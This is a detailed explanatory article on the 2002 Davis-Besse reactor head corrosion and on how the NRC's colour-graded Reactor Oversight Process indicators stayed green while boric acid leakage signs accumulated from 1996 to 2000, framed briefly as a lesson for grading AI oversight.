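# Davis-Besse: the reactor vessel head corrosion that green performance indicators did not show, and its lessons for grading AI oversight

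## The reactor vessel head, boric acid and who was responsible

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining of stainless steel, not designed to hold pressure, had kept the cooling water in. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, had rated the plant's operator a good performer during the years when the hole was probably growing.

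No accident followed, but the NRC still classes the near-failure as a serious safety incident in its *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* (December 2024). In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, ranked it as the most serious safety issue to face the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The case also matters outside nuclear power, because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would grade overseers by measured results, much as the NRC graded reactors. Explaining why the grades missed the hole requires some plumbing and metallurgy.

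### The reactor and its lid

Davis-Besse has a single pressurized water reactor, built by Babcock & Wilcox. Water called the reactor coolant flows through the core at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling, and carries the heat to two steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, and that steam drives the turbine. Without coolant the fuel overheats, so the design puts three barriers between the fuel and the outside: metal tubing around the fuel, the sealed vessel and pipes that hold the coolant (the "reactor coolant pressure boundary"), and the containment building.

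The vessel head is part of the middle barrier. It is a removable dome, about 18 feet across and weighing about 80 tons, that bolts onto the top of the reactor vessel. At Davis-Besse it was made of carbon steel 6.63 inches thick. Carbon steel corrodes, so the manufacturer had lined the inside with stainless steel. The outside was left bare because no water was supposed to reach it.

Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through the head. Each was about 4 inches across, with a wall about 0.6 inches thick. Sixty-one of them served the control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow or stop the nuclear reaction; seven were spares and one carried a vent pipe. Each nozzle sat tightly in a hole through the dome, and a weld near the inner surface sealed it in place. The weld went only part of the way through the steel, and above it the nozzle's outer wall fitted closely against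 bare carbon steel.

Operators manage the reaction in two ways, with control rods and with boron, which absorbs neutrons. They dissolve the boron in the coolant as boric acid and dilute it over the operating cycle as the fuel burns down. Any coolant that leaks from the reactor therefore carries boric acid.

### From a cracked nozzle to a hole in the head

The nozzles were made of Alloy 600, which is mainly nickel, chromium and iron. It resists ordinary corrosion very well, but it can crack under stress in hot reactor coolant, a process engineers call primary water stress corrosion cracking. Some of the stress is left over from machining and welding. That stress is hard to measure, so the cracking is hard to predict.

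A circumferential crack runs around the nozzle tube, while an axial crack runs along its length. Both the industry and the NRC treated axial cracks as less serious because only a circumferential crack could grow far enough for the nozzle to come away from the head. At Davis-Besse, however, coolant leaking through a long axial crack in nozzle 3 probably did most of the damage.

A crack through the nozzle wall above the weld lets a very small amount of coolant into the tight space between nozzle and head. Plant licences allow up to 1 gallon per minute (gpm) of "unidentified leakage", meaning coolant lost from an unknown source. They allow no leakage through the pressure boundary itself, and an operator who finds any must shut down within 36 hours. Until someone finds the leak, however, it counts towards the 1 gpm limit, which amounts to 1,440 gallons a day. After the damage was discovered,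 the NRC set up a Lessons-Learned Task Force of its own staff to study how the agency had missed it. In the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of September 2002, the task force concluded that severe corrosion could proceed at leak rates far below the limit, too small for the installed systems to measure directly.

When coolant leaks out of the high-pressure system, it normally flashes to steam. The steam escapes into the containment air and the boric acid stays behind as a crust of crystals. People at the plant and at the NRC thought this crust fairly harmless because an operating reactor's head is hotter than 500°F and dry boric acid crystals barely attack steel. On this view, the head could corrode only during shutdowns, when it cooled below 212°F and water could lie on it.

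The mistake was to assume that everything on a hot head stays dry. Under some conditions, some of the coolant stays liquid instead of flashing to steam, and liquid boric acid corrodes carbon steel quickly. The NRC task force found several earlier events at other plants where staff had expected dry deposits but the deposits contained wet acid. It also pointed to tests from the early 1990s, described in the corrosion guidebook of the Electric Power Research Institute (the utilities' research body). Those tests showed fast corrosion below the surface of the head, where an inspector looking at the top might see only crust.

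How fast? The task force gave a figure in the range of 4 inches a year for tests that represented a leaking nozzle. At that rate the arithmetic is short:

6.63 inches ÷ 4 inches per year ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months.

Davis-Besse ran for two years between refuelling shutdowns, when the head was normally examined. In the worst case, a leak that began just after a restart and corroded the steel at the full test rate throughout would reach the lining about four months before the next scheduled examination. The actual damage was slower. NRC inspectors judged that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, an average of at most about 1.7 inches a year. The plant must therefore have gone through at least one refuelling shutdown with the damage already under way, and the people working there had a chance to find it.

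The top of the head was hard to see, though. A layer of insulation sat only about 2 inches above it, inside a tall steel structure that supported the control rod drives. Inspectors had to insert a camera through 18 openings at the base of that structure, each 5 by 7 inches. The head also had a second source of boric acid. Bolted flanges joined the drives to the nozzles just above the insulation, and at Babcock & Wilcox plants these flanges often leaked. Davis-Besse had flange leaks throughout its operating life, and the coolant left deposits on the head below, so anyone who found boric acid there could attribute it to the flanges. The main visible sign of something worse was the colour of the deposits, because boric acid is white and corroding carbon steel stains it red or brown.

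If the lining had given way, coolant would have poured out of the reactor vessel. Plants have emergency systems for this kind of accident. GAO wrote that if those had also failed, the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material.

### The warnings of 1991 and 1993

Specialists already knew about every step in this chain. Boric acid had corroded the vessel heads of two other American plants, Turkey Point 4 in Florida and Salem 2 in New Jersey, and the NRC had circulated information about both cases in 1987. In 1988 the NRC asked every operator of a pressurized water reactor to show that it had a programme for finding and controlling such corrosion. In practice these programmes consisted largely of people walking through the plant and looking for deposits.

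In September 1991 a pressure test at Bugey 3, a French reactor that had run for about ten years, revealed a leak from a cracked nozzle in the vessel head. Inspectors then examined heads elsewhere in Europe and in Japan, and found short axial cracks in about 2 percent of the nozzles they examined. From the start, the French regulator worried that cracking could cause a nozzle to break off and could let acid corrode the head. It required operators to remove the insulation and look at the whole head at every shutdown, and to test the nozzles electrically even where nobody had seen signs of cracking. It also concluded that models could not credibly predict which nozzles would crack. Électricité de France, which runs the French reactors, planned to replace all its vessel heads.

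Many American engineers thought the foreign experience did not apply directly to U.S. reactors, partly because Point Beach 1, a Wisconsin reactor that had operated for 23 years, showed no cracks when its owner inspected it in 1994. The Combustion Engineering Owners Group (CEOG), an association of utilities with reactors of another make, could not use the argument that its materials were different. It acknowledged that its members' nozzles were made of the same type of material as those that had cracked in Europe, but still held that cracking was not an immediate safety concern.

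The three American owners' groups all submitted safety assessments in 1993. The one that covered Davis-Besse, from the Babcock & Wilcox Owners Group, foresaw the sequence that later occurred there, but got the pace wrong: a crack works through a nozzle, boric acid collects on the head, and the steel begins to corrode. It estimated that a crack would take at least six years to get through the nozzle wall, and that corrosion could then continue for another six before the head fell short of the engineering code's safety margins. Even if the code had allowed corrosion all the way through the steel, six years would imply an average of only 1.1 inches a year, about a quarter of the rate in the tests. Some NRC staff knew of the test results, but the agency's task force found that most did not.

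NRC staff accepted the industry's case on 19 November 1993. Generic Letter 97-01 (NRC, 1997), a request for information to all operators of pressurized water reactors, later restated their grounds: cracks would run mostly lengthwise, they would leak detectably before a nozzle failed, and walkdown inspections would find the leak before it significantly damaged the head. At Davis-Besse the crack in nozzle 3 did run lengthwise, and the nozzle did not break off. But only the third ground addressed damage to the steel of the head, and neither the NRC nor the industry had checked whether walkdowns could find a leak in time.

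The staff noted in their evaluation at the time that the walkdowns were "not intended for detecting small leaks" and that some plants might run with small undetected leaks. They recommended that operators either examine the head itself or install equipment to detect leaks there while the reactor was running. Monitors for the radioactive isotope nitrogen-13 already existed and could detect a leak of 0.001 gpm, a thousandth of the licence limit. French and Swedish plants installed leak monitoring on their heads, but no American plant installed a system designed to detect nozzle leaks.

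The NRC recommended nozzle inspections but did not require them, partly because testing nozzles by hand would expose workers to radiation. This was a fair objection, although by 1993 the industry had remotely operated tools that reduced the dose. The first American inspections, in 1994, were also reassuring. They found shallow marks in one nozzle at the Oconee plant in South Carolina and three small cracks in one at D.C. Cook in Michigan. In 1996 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, described nozzle cracking as primarily an economic issue. The NRC staff disagreed, and in the 1997 letter the agency asked operators for their inspection plans, but it did not require them to inspect.

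In 1994 an engineer at Davis-Besse questioned whether the plant had been right to close its file on the nozzle issue. Staff closed his query two months later with a note that the NRC had recommended the closer visual inspection but did not require it.

### The company, the regulator and its checks

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company held the plant's licence and, under American law, had the primary responsibility for running the reactor safely. The NRC sets the rules, grants licences, inspects plants and can order a shutdown. Five commissioners, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, head the agency. In 2004 it had about 2,900 employees, oversaw 104 licensed reactors and drew most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulated.

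The NRC's closest contact with a plant is through its resident inspectors, who are stationed on site. Davis-Besse had two of them at the time of its refuelling shutdown in 2000. They answered to the NRC's Region III office in Lisle, Illinois, which ran resident offices at 16 sites across the Midwest. The region dealt with headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, where most of the specialists in cracking and corrosion worked. An inspector who did not recognise a sign of corrosion therefore depended on somebody reporting it to a person who would.

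Inspectors also saw only a sample of what went on. A licensee typically writes several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, and the NRC picks out those that seem most important to safety. For the rest, it relies on a rule that requires licensees to give it complete and accurate information. When GAO circulated its draft findings, the NRC complained that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the agency must rely on licensees for information. GAO added a passage on the rule but maintained that oversight should not depend on it unduly.

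Three bodies later examined the NRC's conduct. The agency's own Lessons-Learned Task Force, which had an observer from the State of Ohio for part of its work, concluded that the damage had been preventable. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, which is part of the agency but independent of its chain of command, published a report in December 2002 on the regulation of the plant and another in October 2003 on what inspectors did during the 2000 shutdown. GAO, which is outside the agency, conducted its review from November 2002 to May 2004. It did not examine FirstEnergy's conduct because NRC investigators and the Department of Justice were still trying to establish what the company had known about the state of the vessel head.

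## How the NRC graded reactors by colour from April 2000

Before April 2000 the NRC judged Davis-Besse, like every other American reactor, mainly on the opinions of NRC managers. Every 18 to 24 months it graded each plant in a few broad areas under its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) programme. At a separate senior management meeting, top officials chose the worst plants for a "watch list".

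The results were often hard to explain. The NRC later recounted that its commissioners ordered a review of the senior management meeting in June 1996, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen completed a study of it that December. The firm identified 10 plants that had stayed off the watch list although their performance data resembled those of plants on it. GAO cited this finding in May 1997, when it concluded that the list had not consistently identified problem plants. Several current and former inspectors also told GAO that they could not easily distinguish a safe plant from an unsafe one. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a critique by EFMR, a group that monitors nuclear plants in Pennsylvania, quotes these passages. A place on the list did not guarantee improvement either. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a 2011 review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group,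 reports that the Dresden plant in Illinois spent 8 of SALP's last 10 years on the list.

In March 1998 NRC staff proposed a replacement that would score each inspection finding for safety significance, add up the scores in each area and compare the totals with thresholds. The commissioners had doubts about the scoring, the apparent use of enforcement to drive the grades, and the use of colours to label performance. Meanwhile the Nuclear Energy Institute had drawn up a rival plan that relied on a few measurable indicators, each with one band in which the utility dealt with problems itself, another in which the regulator responded, and a third for unacceptable performance. After a four-day public workshop that autumn, the staff produced a design with bands much like the industry's, and labelled them by colour despite the commissioners' concerns.

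The NRC suspended SALP in September 1998 and relied on interim plant performance reviews and the annual senior management meeting until the new process was ready. William Travers, the head of the NRC's staff, set out the new design in two papers to the commissioners. *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Travers, 1999) described the framework in January, and *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)* (Travers, 1999) added a method for rating inspection findings in March. The commissioners approved the concepts and a pilot that June, but their secretary told the staff in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) that the pilot needed more time.

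The NRC tried the Reactor Oversight Process at 13 reactors on nine sites. An evaluation panel thought it workable but, the NRC reported, had some concerns about the accuracy and timeliness of the data that companies supplied. The process began at all plants on 2 April 2000.

### Cornerstones, indicators and colours

The staff worked down from the agency's legal duty to protect the public and asked what a plant had to do well for the NRC to meet it. They arrived at seven "cornerstones":

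- **Initiating events:** keep down the number of upsets, such as sudden shutdowns, that could start an accident.
- **Mitigating systems:** keep the equipment that would stop an accident, such as emergency pumps and generators, ready to work.
- **Barrier integrity:** keep the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and the containment sound.
- **Emergency preparedness:** be able to carry out the emergency plan.
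- **Public radiation safety:** limit releases of radioactive material.
- **Occupational radiation safety:** limit workers' exposure.
- **Physical protection:** guard against sabotage.

The vessel head, as part of the reactor coolant system, fell under barrier integrity.

For each cornerstone, the staff looked for numbers that would track performance. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2001), which the institute wrote with NRC staff and licensees, defined 18 indicators. Each licensee calculated its own indicators from its own records and emailed the data to the NRC by the 21st of the month after each quarter ended. Reporting was voluntary, and NRC inspectors checked the numbers about once a year.

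The NRC then gave each indicator a colour. Each colour had the same meaning across all seven cornerstones, defined partly by core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of damage to a reactor's core.

| Colour | Performance | Typical added chance of core damage, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Within the normal range; cornerstone objectives fully met | Close to none |
| White | Outside the normal range; small loss of safety margin; still within licence limits | Up to 1 in 100,000 |
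| Yellow | Significant loss of margin; licence limits reached or exceeded | Up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Unacceptable loss of margin | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Plants would not normally operate in the red band. The staff thought that even there, some margin would remain before the public faced undue risk.

### Setting the thresholds

The boundary between green and white mattered most because it decided whether the NRC would do anything extra. For initiating events and mitigating systems, the staff based it on plants' past performance, using a method described in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024). The Nuclear Energy Institute supplied charts of each plant's highest recorded value on each indicator, and the staff picked a round number that left about 95 percent of plants in green. They considered using the average plus two standard deviations instead, but a few very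 bad plants could have raised that threshold and made it too lenient.

The data came from 1995 to 1997. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Program Evaluation*, a review covering 2005, the staff chose those years because they were the most recent available and the agency considered the industry's performance in them acceptable. With 104 reactors, 5 percent is about five plants outside green on each indicator. Indicators soon left green much less often than that.

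The staff set the higher thresholds using probabilistic risk assessment, which uses a computer model of a plant to estimate how likely combinations of failures are to damage the core. They used 13 such models and results from 12 more that the industry supplied. They worsened an indicator's value until the estimated core damage frequency rose by 1 in 100,000 a year, and set the white/yellow threshold there. The yellow/red threshold was the value at which the increase reached 1 in 10,000 a year.

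The indicator for unplanned scrams, meaning sudden unscheduled shutdowns of the reactor, had all three thresholds. A licensee divided its scrams over the past year by the hours the reactor had run and multiplied by 7,000, roughly the number of hours a typical plant ran in a year. A plant with three scrams in 6,000 hours would score

3 ÷ 6,000 × 7,000 = 3.5.

The plant would be white, because the white band began above 3. Yellow began above 6 and red above 25, which is about one scram for every 12 days of running.

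The 95 percent rule compared plants with one another, so a weakness common to all of them would become part of the normal range. Risk models do not have that problem, but they can grade only what they include. For some indicators, the estimated risk hardly changed even when the staff changed the input a great deal.

Neither method worked for the barrier indicators, so the staff used the limits in each plant's licence. An indicator turned white above 50 percent of the limit and yellow above 100 percent. It had no red band, because a plant that exceeded the limit would have to shut down soon anyway. The yellow band therefore added little, since the licence already required the operator to act at that point. Any early warning had to come from the white band.

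### Testing the indicators against plants with known grades

Before adopting the indicators, the NRC checked whether they would have picked out plants that it already considered bad. The industry ran its own comparison first, on eight plants that it rated from excellent to declining and eight from the watch list. The NRC then used 17 reactors, which its senior management meeting had placed in four groups:

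- **Superior:** Callaway and Vogtle 1 and 2.
- **Average:** Davis-Besse, Point Beach 1 and 2, and Three Mile Island 1.
- **Declining:** Cooper, D.C. Cook 1 and 2, and Hope Creek.
- **Watch list:** Crystal River, Indian Point 3, Maine Yankee, and Millstone 1, 2 and 3.

The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones, but were worse at separating average plants, including Davis-Besse, from the rest. Much of the distinction came from two indicators unrelated to leaks. One counted unplanned changes in reactor power, and the other counted events that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job. The count of safety-system events alone identified every plant on the watch list and every declining one.

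Some plants had earned poor ratings because of design faults or other problems that no valid indicator measured. NRC staff expected inspections to catch those problems.

This check was reasonable, but it could show only whether the indicators agreed with the NRC's existing opinion of a plant. Those opinions came from the senior management meeting, whose inconsistency had helped prompt the reform. A plant with a serious problem that the agency had not noticed would have entered the test with a good or average grade, and a green result would have looked like a success.

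In public comments on an earlier proposal in 1998, most respondents thought that indicators would be timely and comprehensive enough to protect the public. Industry groups, licensees, and their contractors and lawyers sent 19 of the 26 responses. One member of the public objected that measures of safety system reliability did not accurately reflect long-standing design problems.

### What the leakage indicator measured

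Barrier integrity had two indicators when the process began. One tracked radioactivity in the coolant, which rises when fuel cladding fails, and the other tracked coolant leakage. The staff had also proposed an indicator for containment leakage but dropped it after the pilot, partly because licensees could choose between two test methods and only one required a record of the leakage as found.

The January 1999 paper listed the coolant indicator simply as the "RCS leak rate" (RCS stands for reactor coolant system), as a percentage of the licence limit. Licences contain more than one leakage limit, however, and the choice between them matters a great deal. The industry guideline is exact on this point. Each month the licensee took its highest reading of identified leakage, meaning leakage from a known source, and calculated

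indicator = (highest identified leakage in the month ÷ licence limit on identified leakage) × 100.

Both quantities are in gallons per minute (gpm). A result of 50 percent or less was green, more than 50 percent was white, and more than 100 percent was yellow. In the guideline's example, the limit is 10 gpm, so a month with a maximum of 6 gpm gives 60 percent, which is white, and a month with a maximum of 4 gpm gives 40 percent, which is green.

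The NRC's Lessons-Learned Task Force treated the indicator as a measure of unidentified leakage. Both the guideline and the agency's evaluation for 2005 contradict that reading; the evaluation mentions a proposal to monitor unidentified leakage "instead of identified leakage". The 2001 edition of the guideline took effect in January 2002, only two months before the discovery of the cavity. But its list of major changes does not mention the leakage indicator, so the earlier edition very probably defined it the same way.

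The guideline's one exception was that a plant whose licence had no limit on identified leakage reported its total leakage instead. Pressurized water reactors normally have such a limit, and if Davis-Besse did, its indicator covered only identified leakage. Either way, no NRC indicator tracked unidentified leakage separately.

Suppose a plant has 0.2 gpm of identified leakage and 0.8 gpm of unidentified leakage in one month. Its licence allows 10 gpm of identified leakage and 1 gpm of unidentified leakage.

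| Leakage counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identified, as the guideline required | 0.2 ÷ 10 × 100 | 2 percent, green |
| Total, against a limit of 10 gpm | 1.0 ÷ 10 × 100 | 10 percent, green |
| Unidentified, had the NRC used it | 0.8 ÷ 1 × 100 | 80 percent, white |

The plant is close to a limit that would force it to act, and its indicator stands at 2 percent.

A cracked nozzle could hardly have affected this indicator. The calculation excluded unidentified leakage, and a nozzle's leakage counted as unidentified until somebody found the crack. The operator then had to shut the reactor down anyway.

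Switching to unidentified leakage would have helped, though perhaps not enough, because a 0.1 gpm leak would have reached only 10 percent of the limit. To catch a leak that small, the staff would have needed a much lower threshold or a way to notice a small, lasting rise above a plant's usual level.

### Inspections and the colours of findings

The NRC meant the indicators to be used alongside inspections. The technical group behind the framework wrote that the two together would give a broad sample of a plant's performance but would not cover every aspect of its design and operation. The group also expected a few significant events to continue to occur "with little or no indication of declining performance".

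Every plant, however good its record, received a minimum programme that the staff called the baseline inspection. Inspectors examined areas that the performance indicators covered only partly or not at all, and checked that the licensee's indicator data were correct. They also reviewed how well the licensee found and fixed its own problems. The more fully an indicator measured an area, the less they inspected it.

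The yearly inspection list for barrier integrity included work during refuelling shutdowns and the licensee's own periodic examinations of its equipment. An inspector who followed up either could in principle have asked about the state of the vessel head, a question the leakage indicator would not have prompted.

The NRC also gave inspection findings a colour, so that it could weigh them alongside the indicators. The March 1999 paper introduced the method, which the staff named the Significance Determination Process. Inspectors first screened out problems with little or no effect on risk. They sent the rest for closer evaluation, and the agency could order a detailed analysis if the first estimate warranted one. A white finding and a white indicator were supposed to have the same safety significance and bring the same response.

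The process first covered the three cornerstones most directly related to reactor accidents: initiating events, mitigating systems and barrier integrity. The staff checked it against past records from four sites and judged it ready for the pilot. They had not yet written the methods for emergency preparedness, radiation, security, fire protection and risks during shutdown.

Commenters then asked what would happen at a plant with many minor problems that together pointed to a serious one. Travers replied that the staff would keep recording problems below the white threshold, and that the agency's research office was studying whether it could develop a way to add up their risk. The staff also intended to assess simultaneous problems together. But the January paper had already accepted that the NRC might treat low-significance findings as low-significance "even if numerous".

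The NRC took a similar approach to habits that affect a whole plant, such as how carefully people work, whether staff feel free to raise safety concerns, and whether management corrects faults. NRC staff thought poor habits would show up as root causes of trouble elsewhere, so they created no cornerstone for these habits. If the results under the seven cornerstones were good, the NRC would infer that the habits were good too. This inference is weakest where a neglected fault takes years to affect anything the cornerstones measure.

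### The Action Matrix

Each quarter the NRC used the combined colours of a plant's indicators and findings to place the plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. The column determined the agency's response. The summary below uses the January 1999 version of the table, which the staff revised in some details that March, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' names for the columns.

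| Column | What put a plant there | Main NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee Response | Everything green | Baseline inspection only; the licensee corrects its own problems |
| Regulatory Response | One or two whites, in different cornerstones | Follow-up inspection; the regional branch chief or senior resident inspector meets the licensee |
| Degraded Cornerstone | Two whites in one cornerstone, one yellow, or any three whites | Inspection of the cause; regional managers meet the licensee, which assesses itself under NRC oversight |
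| Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Several degraded cornerstones, a repeated one, or several yellows | Team inspection; improvement plan; formal demand for information, or an order |
| Unacceptable Performance | Overall red performance | Order to change, suspend or revoke the licence; the commissioners meet the company's senior managers |

Travers wrote that the table did not rule out a stronger or weaker response by the staff if there was a justification for it, so long as the grades did not change. This kept the measurement of a plant separate from the decision about how to respond, so anyone could see when the agency had made an exception.

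The matrix also replaced most fines. The NRC would normally stop issuing civil penalties for violations that the new process could rate, and would rely on the extra inspections as the incentive to improve. Minor violations went into the licensee's own programme for correcting problems. The agency kept its older enforcement methods for deliberate wrongdoing, actual harm such as an overexposure, and violations that interfered with its oversight of a plant.

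### The case for the design, and what the regions gave up

SALP had graded each plant about every 18 months, and the owner could not easily tell what would change the grade. Now anyone could look up a plant's colours every quarter, see which threshold it had crossed and know roughly what the NRC would do next. Two plants with the same results were meant to get the same treatment, whichever regional office oversaw them. Inspectors were meant to spend their hours on the equipment that mattered most to accident risk, and Travers expected the process to need fewer hours overall.

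Critics of the agency also saw the attraction. In *Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*, Lochbaum praised the staff in 1999 for comprehensive and thorough recommendations. His organisation later gave Palo Verde in Arizona as an example of the process working well. When the plant's indicators and findings began to slip, the owner blamed isolated events. Extra inspections found more such events, the plant moved from column to column, and the owner eventually replaced its senior managers.

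The Union of Concerned Scientists disputed the claim to objectivity. Indicators were nearly always green, so inspection findings usually decided a plant's column, and rating a finding involved judgement. Staff might have to decide, for example, whether maintenance workers should have diagnosed a fault the first time a part failed. The organisation also repeated accounts from NRC insiders. In one, managers issued a finding as green after their staff had recommended yellow, because the agency had no inspectors to spare for the follow-up. These accounts are anonymous and hard to check, but the NRC did have an incentive to rate findings green, since every colour above green committed it to more work.

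Travers had not claimed to remove judgement altogether. He wrote that assessment would be "only as good as the performance data and inspection findings that feed it". If neither indicators nor inspectors detected a problem, a plant stayed in the first column.

The NRC's regional offices lost much of their freedom to act on a suspicion. Under the old programme, they could add "initiative" inspections to the core inspections that every plant received. The new programme kept the name but tied the extra hours to an event or to criteria in the assessment process, which ordinarily meant that a plant had to cross a threshold. The NRC explained on its website that a plant whose indicators and findings were all green would receive only the baseline programme. A regional manager who was uneasy about such a plant could still ask for an exception, but had to justify it.

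The NRC's policy was to station one more resident inspector at a site than the site had reactors, so Davis-Besse, with one reactor, had two. Travers listed the policy among the matters to revisit, because it might conflict with giving good performers only the baseline level of inspection.

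## Signs of the leak and the grades the plant received, 1996 to 2002

While the vessel head was corroding, the Davis-Besse staff kept station logs, videotapes and reports on anything that needed attention, and the NRC kept inspection reports and periodic letters giving its overall judgement of the plant. The NRC's Lessons-Learned Task Force reviewed these records in the summer of 2002, and most of this section draws on its work. The task force already knew about the hole, so a sign that looks obvious in its account may have seemed ordinary to someone who noticed only that sign, in passing. Still, several of the signs puzzled people at the plant at the time, and some of those people wrote down what puzzled them.

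The task force concentrated on the years from 1996, which is roughly when it thought the corrosion began.

### 1996 and 1997: a light dusting

Nobody at Davis-Besse could easily see the whole head. In March 1990 engineers proposed cutting several large openings in the structure around it. Managers cancelled the job in September 1992, saying that better cameras had made it unnecessary and that staff had cleaned the head successfully in the last three shutdowns without the openings. Engineers proposed the openings again in May 1994, but the committees that chose the work for each shutdown put them off at least 11 times, saying that safety did not require them and that not every other Babcock & Wilcox plant had made them.

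During the 1996 refuelling shutdown, staff pushed a camera through the small holes at the base of the structure over the reactor vessel head. Their tape shows a light dusting of boric acid on the head, with more around some nozzles. At nozzle 67, near the edge of the head, the deposits were rust-red and the steel had what looked like light surface corrosion. An engineer reported that he could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the surface, and that it was hard to tell whether the boric acid came from the flanges above the head or from a nozzle.

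Nobody answered that question. Staff found no leaking flanges during the 1996 shutdown. Their evaluation of the corrosion covered nozzle 67 but not the centre of the head, where boric acid remained after cleaning. The report stayed open for nearly three years. Staff then closed it, partly because they assumed that dry boric acid would not attack a hot head.

In May 1997, workers touring the containment building saw boric acid on a tank and on one of the containment air coolers, the large units that keep the building's air at a safe temperature. The task force could not establish what anyone did about it.

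The NRC credited the plant with a high level of safety performance in its last grade under SALP, its old grading programme. The grade covered 22 January 1995 to 18 January 1997, which included the 1996 shutdown.

### 1998: the spray valve

During the next refuelling shutdown, in spring 1998, the camera operators recorded less of the head than they had in 1996. For much of the tape the camera pointed up at the insulation, and the operators' commentary did not mention the boric acid building up around some nozzles. More of the boric acid was red or brown than in 1996. Vacuuming removed the deposits near the edge, except for some that were stuck, but left larger amounts towards the centre.

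Engineers blamed the deposits on flange leaks in earlier operating cycles, and took their rusty colour to mean that they were old. But staff had found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998, while the deposits had been growing since 1994. The task force thought this strongly suggested a leaking nozzle. An NRC inspector was at the plant at about the same time to watch a test on a control rod drive housing weld. He later did not remember seeing boric acid on the head.

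The same shutdown revealed a different leak that should have changed how people at the plant thought about boric acid. Coolant had been seeping through the packing, or seal, of a spray valve on the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant at the right pressure. Boric acid in the coolant had badly corroded the valve's frame and fasteners. After the plant restarted, the packing leaked again. Staff judged the leak acceptable and repeatedly entered the containment building to monitor it. The plant shut down after a tornado in June, and twice more in July to clean the steam generators, but staff did not repair the valve. They fitted a device for injecting sealant instead.

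On later visits they noticed some of the valve's nuts were missing. In October 1998, during an unplanned shutdown, they found some of the nuts were carbon steel, though the design called for stainless. The acid had eaten away 30 percent of one of the eight nuts holding the valve together, 93 percent of another and all of a third. One engineer described the boric acid piled against the containment wall as a "sand dune".

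The NRC's senior resident inspector did a special inspection of the event on his own. On 6 August 1999 the agency cited the plant for a Severity Level III violation, which it classed as escalated enforcement, for using the wrong nuts and not correcting the problem effectively. The licensee had promised a better procedure for controlling boric acid and training for managers and technical staff. The training lasted an hour and missed some of the people who later dealt with the deposits on the head. NRC guidance called for inspectors to check whether the licensee had kept its promises, but the inspectors did not check. Some managers in the NRC's Region III office saw the event mainly as a mix-up over materials.

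In May 2001, a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons of the spray valve at an industry workshop on boric acid corrosion. One lesson was that staff had failed to recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of major metal loss. The last slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" By then, staff at the plant had found red or brown deposits on the vessel head in three successive refuelling shutdowns.

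Another valve leaked in December 1998. The plant planned to fix only the packing, until an NRC inspector asked whether the bolts might have corroded as they had on the spray valve. Workers took off the insulation and found coolant escaping around three-quarters of the joint between the valve's body and its cover, though this time the bolts were sound. The NRC's inspection report praised the plant's efforts to limit the leak, but its summary did not mention that the inspector had prompted them. The agency drew heavily on such summaries when it assessed a plant, so the episode counted in Davis-Besse's favour.

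### November 1998 to early 2000: leakage, coolers and filters

Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse had normally been less than 0.1 gallons per minute, against a licence limit of 1. It rose about tenfold in the last four months of 1998.

Most of the rise in unidentified leakage came from a deliberate change to the pressurizer's relief valve piping. The pressurizer has safety relief valves that open if the pressure gets too high, and a little steam can seep past them even when they are shut. Drain lines carried this seepage to a tank, where operators could measure it and count it as identified leakage. In 1997 engineers became concerned that an uneven discharge from a relief valve could overstress its pipe connection, so in October 1998 workers cut open the thin disks that sealed the discharge pipes and severed the drain lines. Seepage then went into the air of the containment building and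 counted as unidentified. Engineers later decided that the original concern was unfounded, and workers restored the pipes during a shutdown in spring 1999.

| Date | Unidentified leakage | Share of the 1 gpm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 1998 | Normally below 0.1 gpm | Below 10 percent |
| By the end of January 1999 | Above 0.5 gpm | More than 50 percent |
| April 1999 | Above 0.75 gpm, the plant's own criterion for concern | More than 75 percent |
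| Highest monthly average, 1999 | 0.8 gpm | 80 percent |
| May 1999 to February 2002 | 0.1 to 0.3 gpm | 10 to 30 percent |

The repair lowered the leak rate, but soon after the shutdown it was still three to five times the 1995 to 1998 average. The source of the remaining leakage was unknown.

Fouling of the coolers was another sign of a leak. Boric acid particles in the air settled on their fins and restricted the airflow, and between November 1998 and May 1999 workers cleaned them 17 times with the reactor running, about once every ten days. The plant attributed this mainly to the relief valves. The task force doubted that explanation because the valves release steam from the top of the pressurizer, and steam carries far less boric acid than liquid coolant does. After the repair, workers had to clean the coolers another 11 times, twice before the April 2000 refuelling and nine times after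 it. The cleanings were most frequent early in an operating cycle, when the coolant holds the most boric acid, as one would expect if coolant was still leaking.

Cleaning the coolers became routine. The engineer in charge of them told the task force that as soon as workers had finished one cleaning, he filed the paperwork for the next. Technicians began to schedule other jobs inside the building for the same time. Workers at first cleaned the coolers with a pressure washer that had a kerosene heater, and in April 2000 it set off a fire alarm in the control room. By the last operating cycle before the discovery, cooler cleaning was among the jobs that exposed workers to the most radiation.

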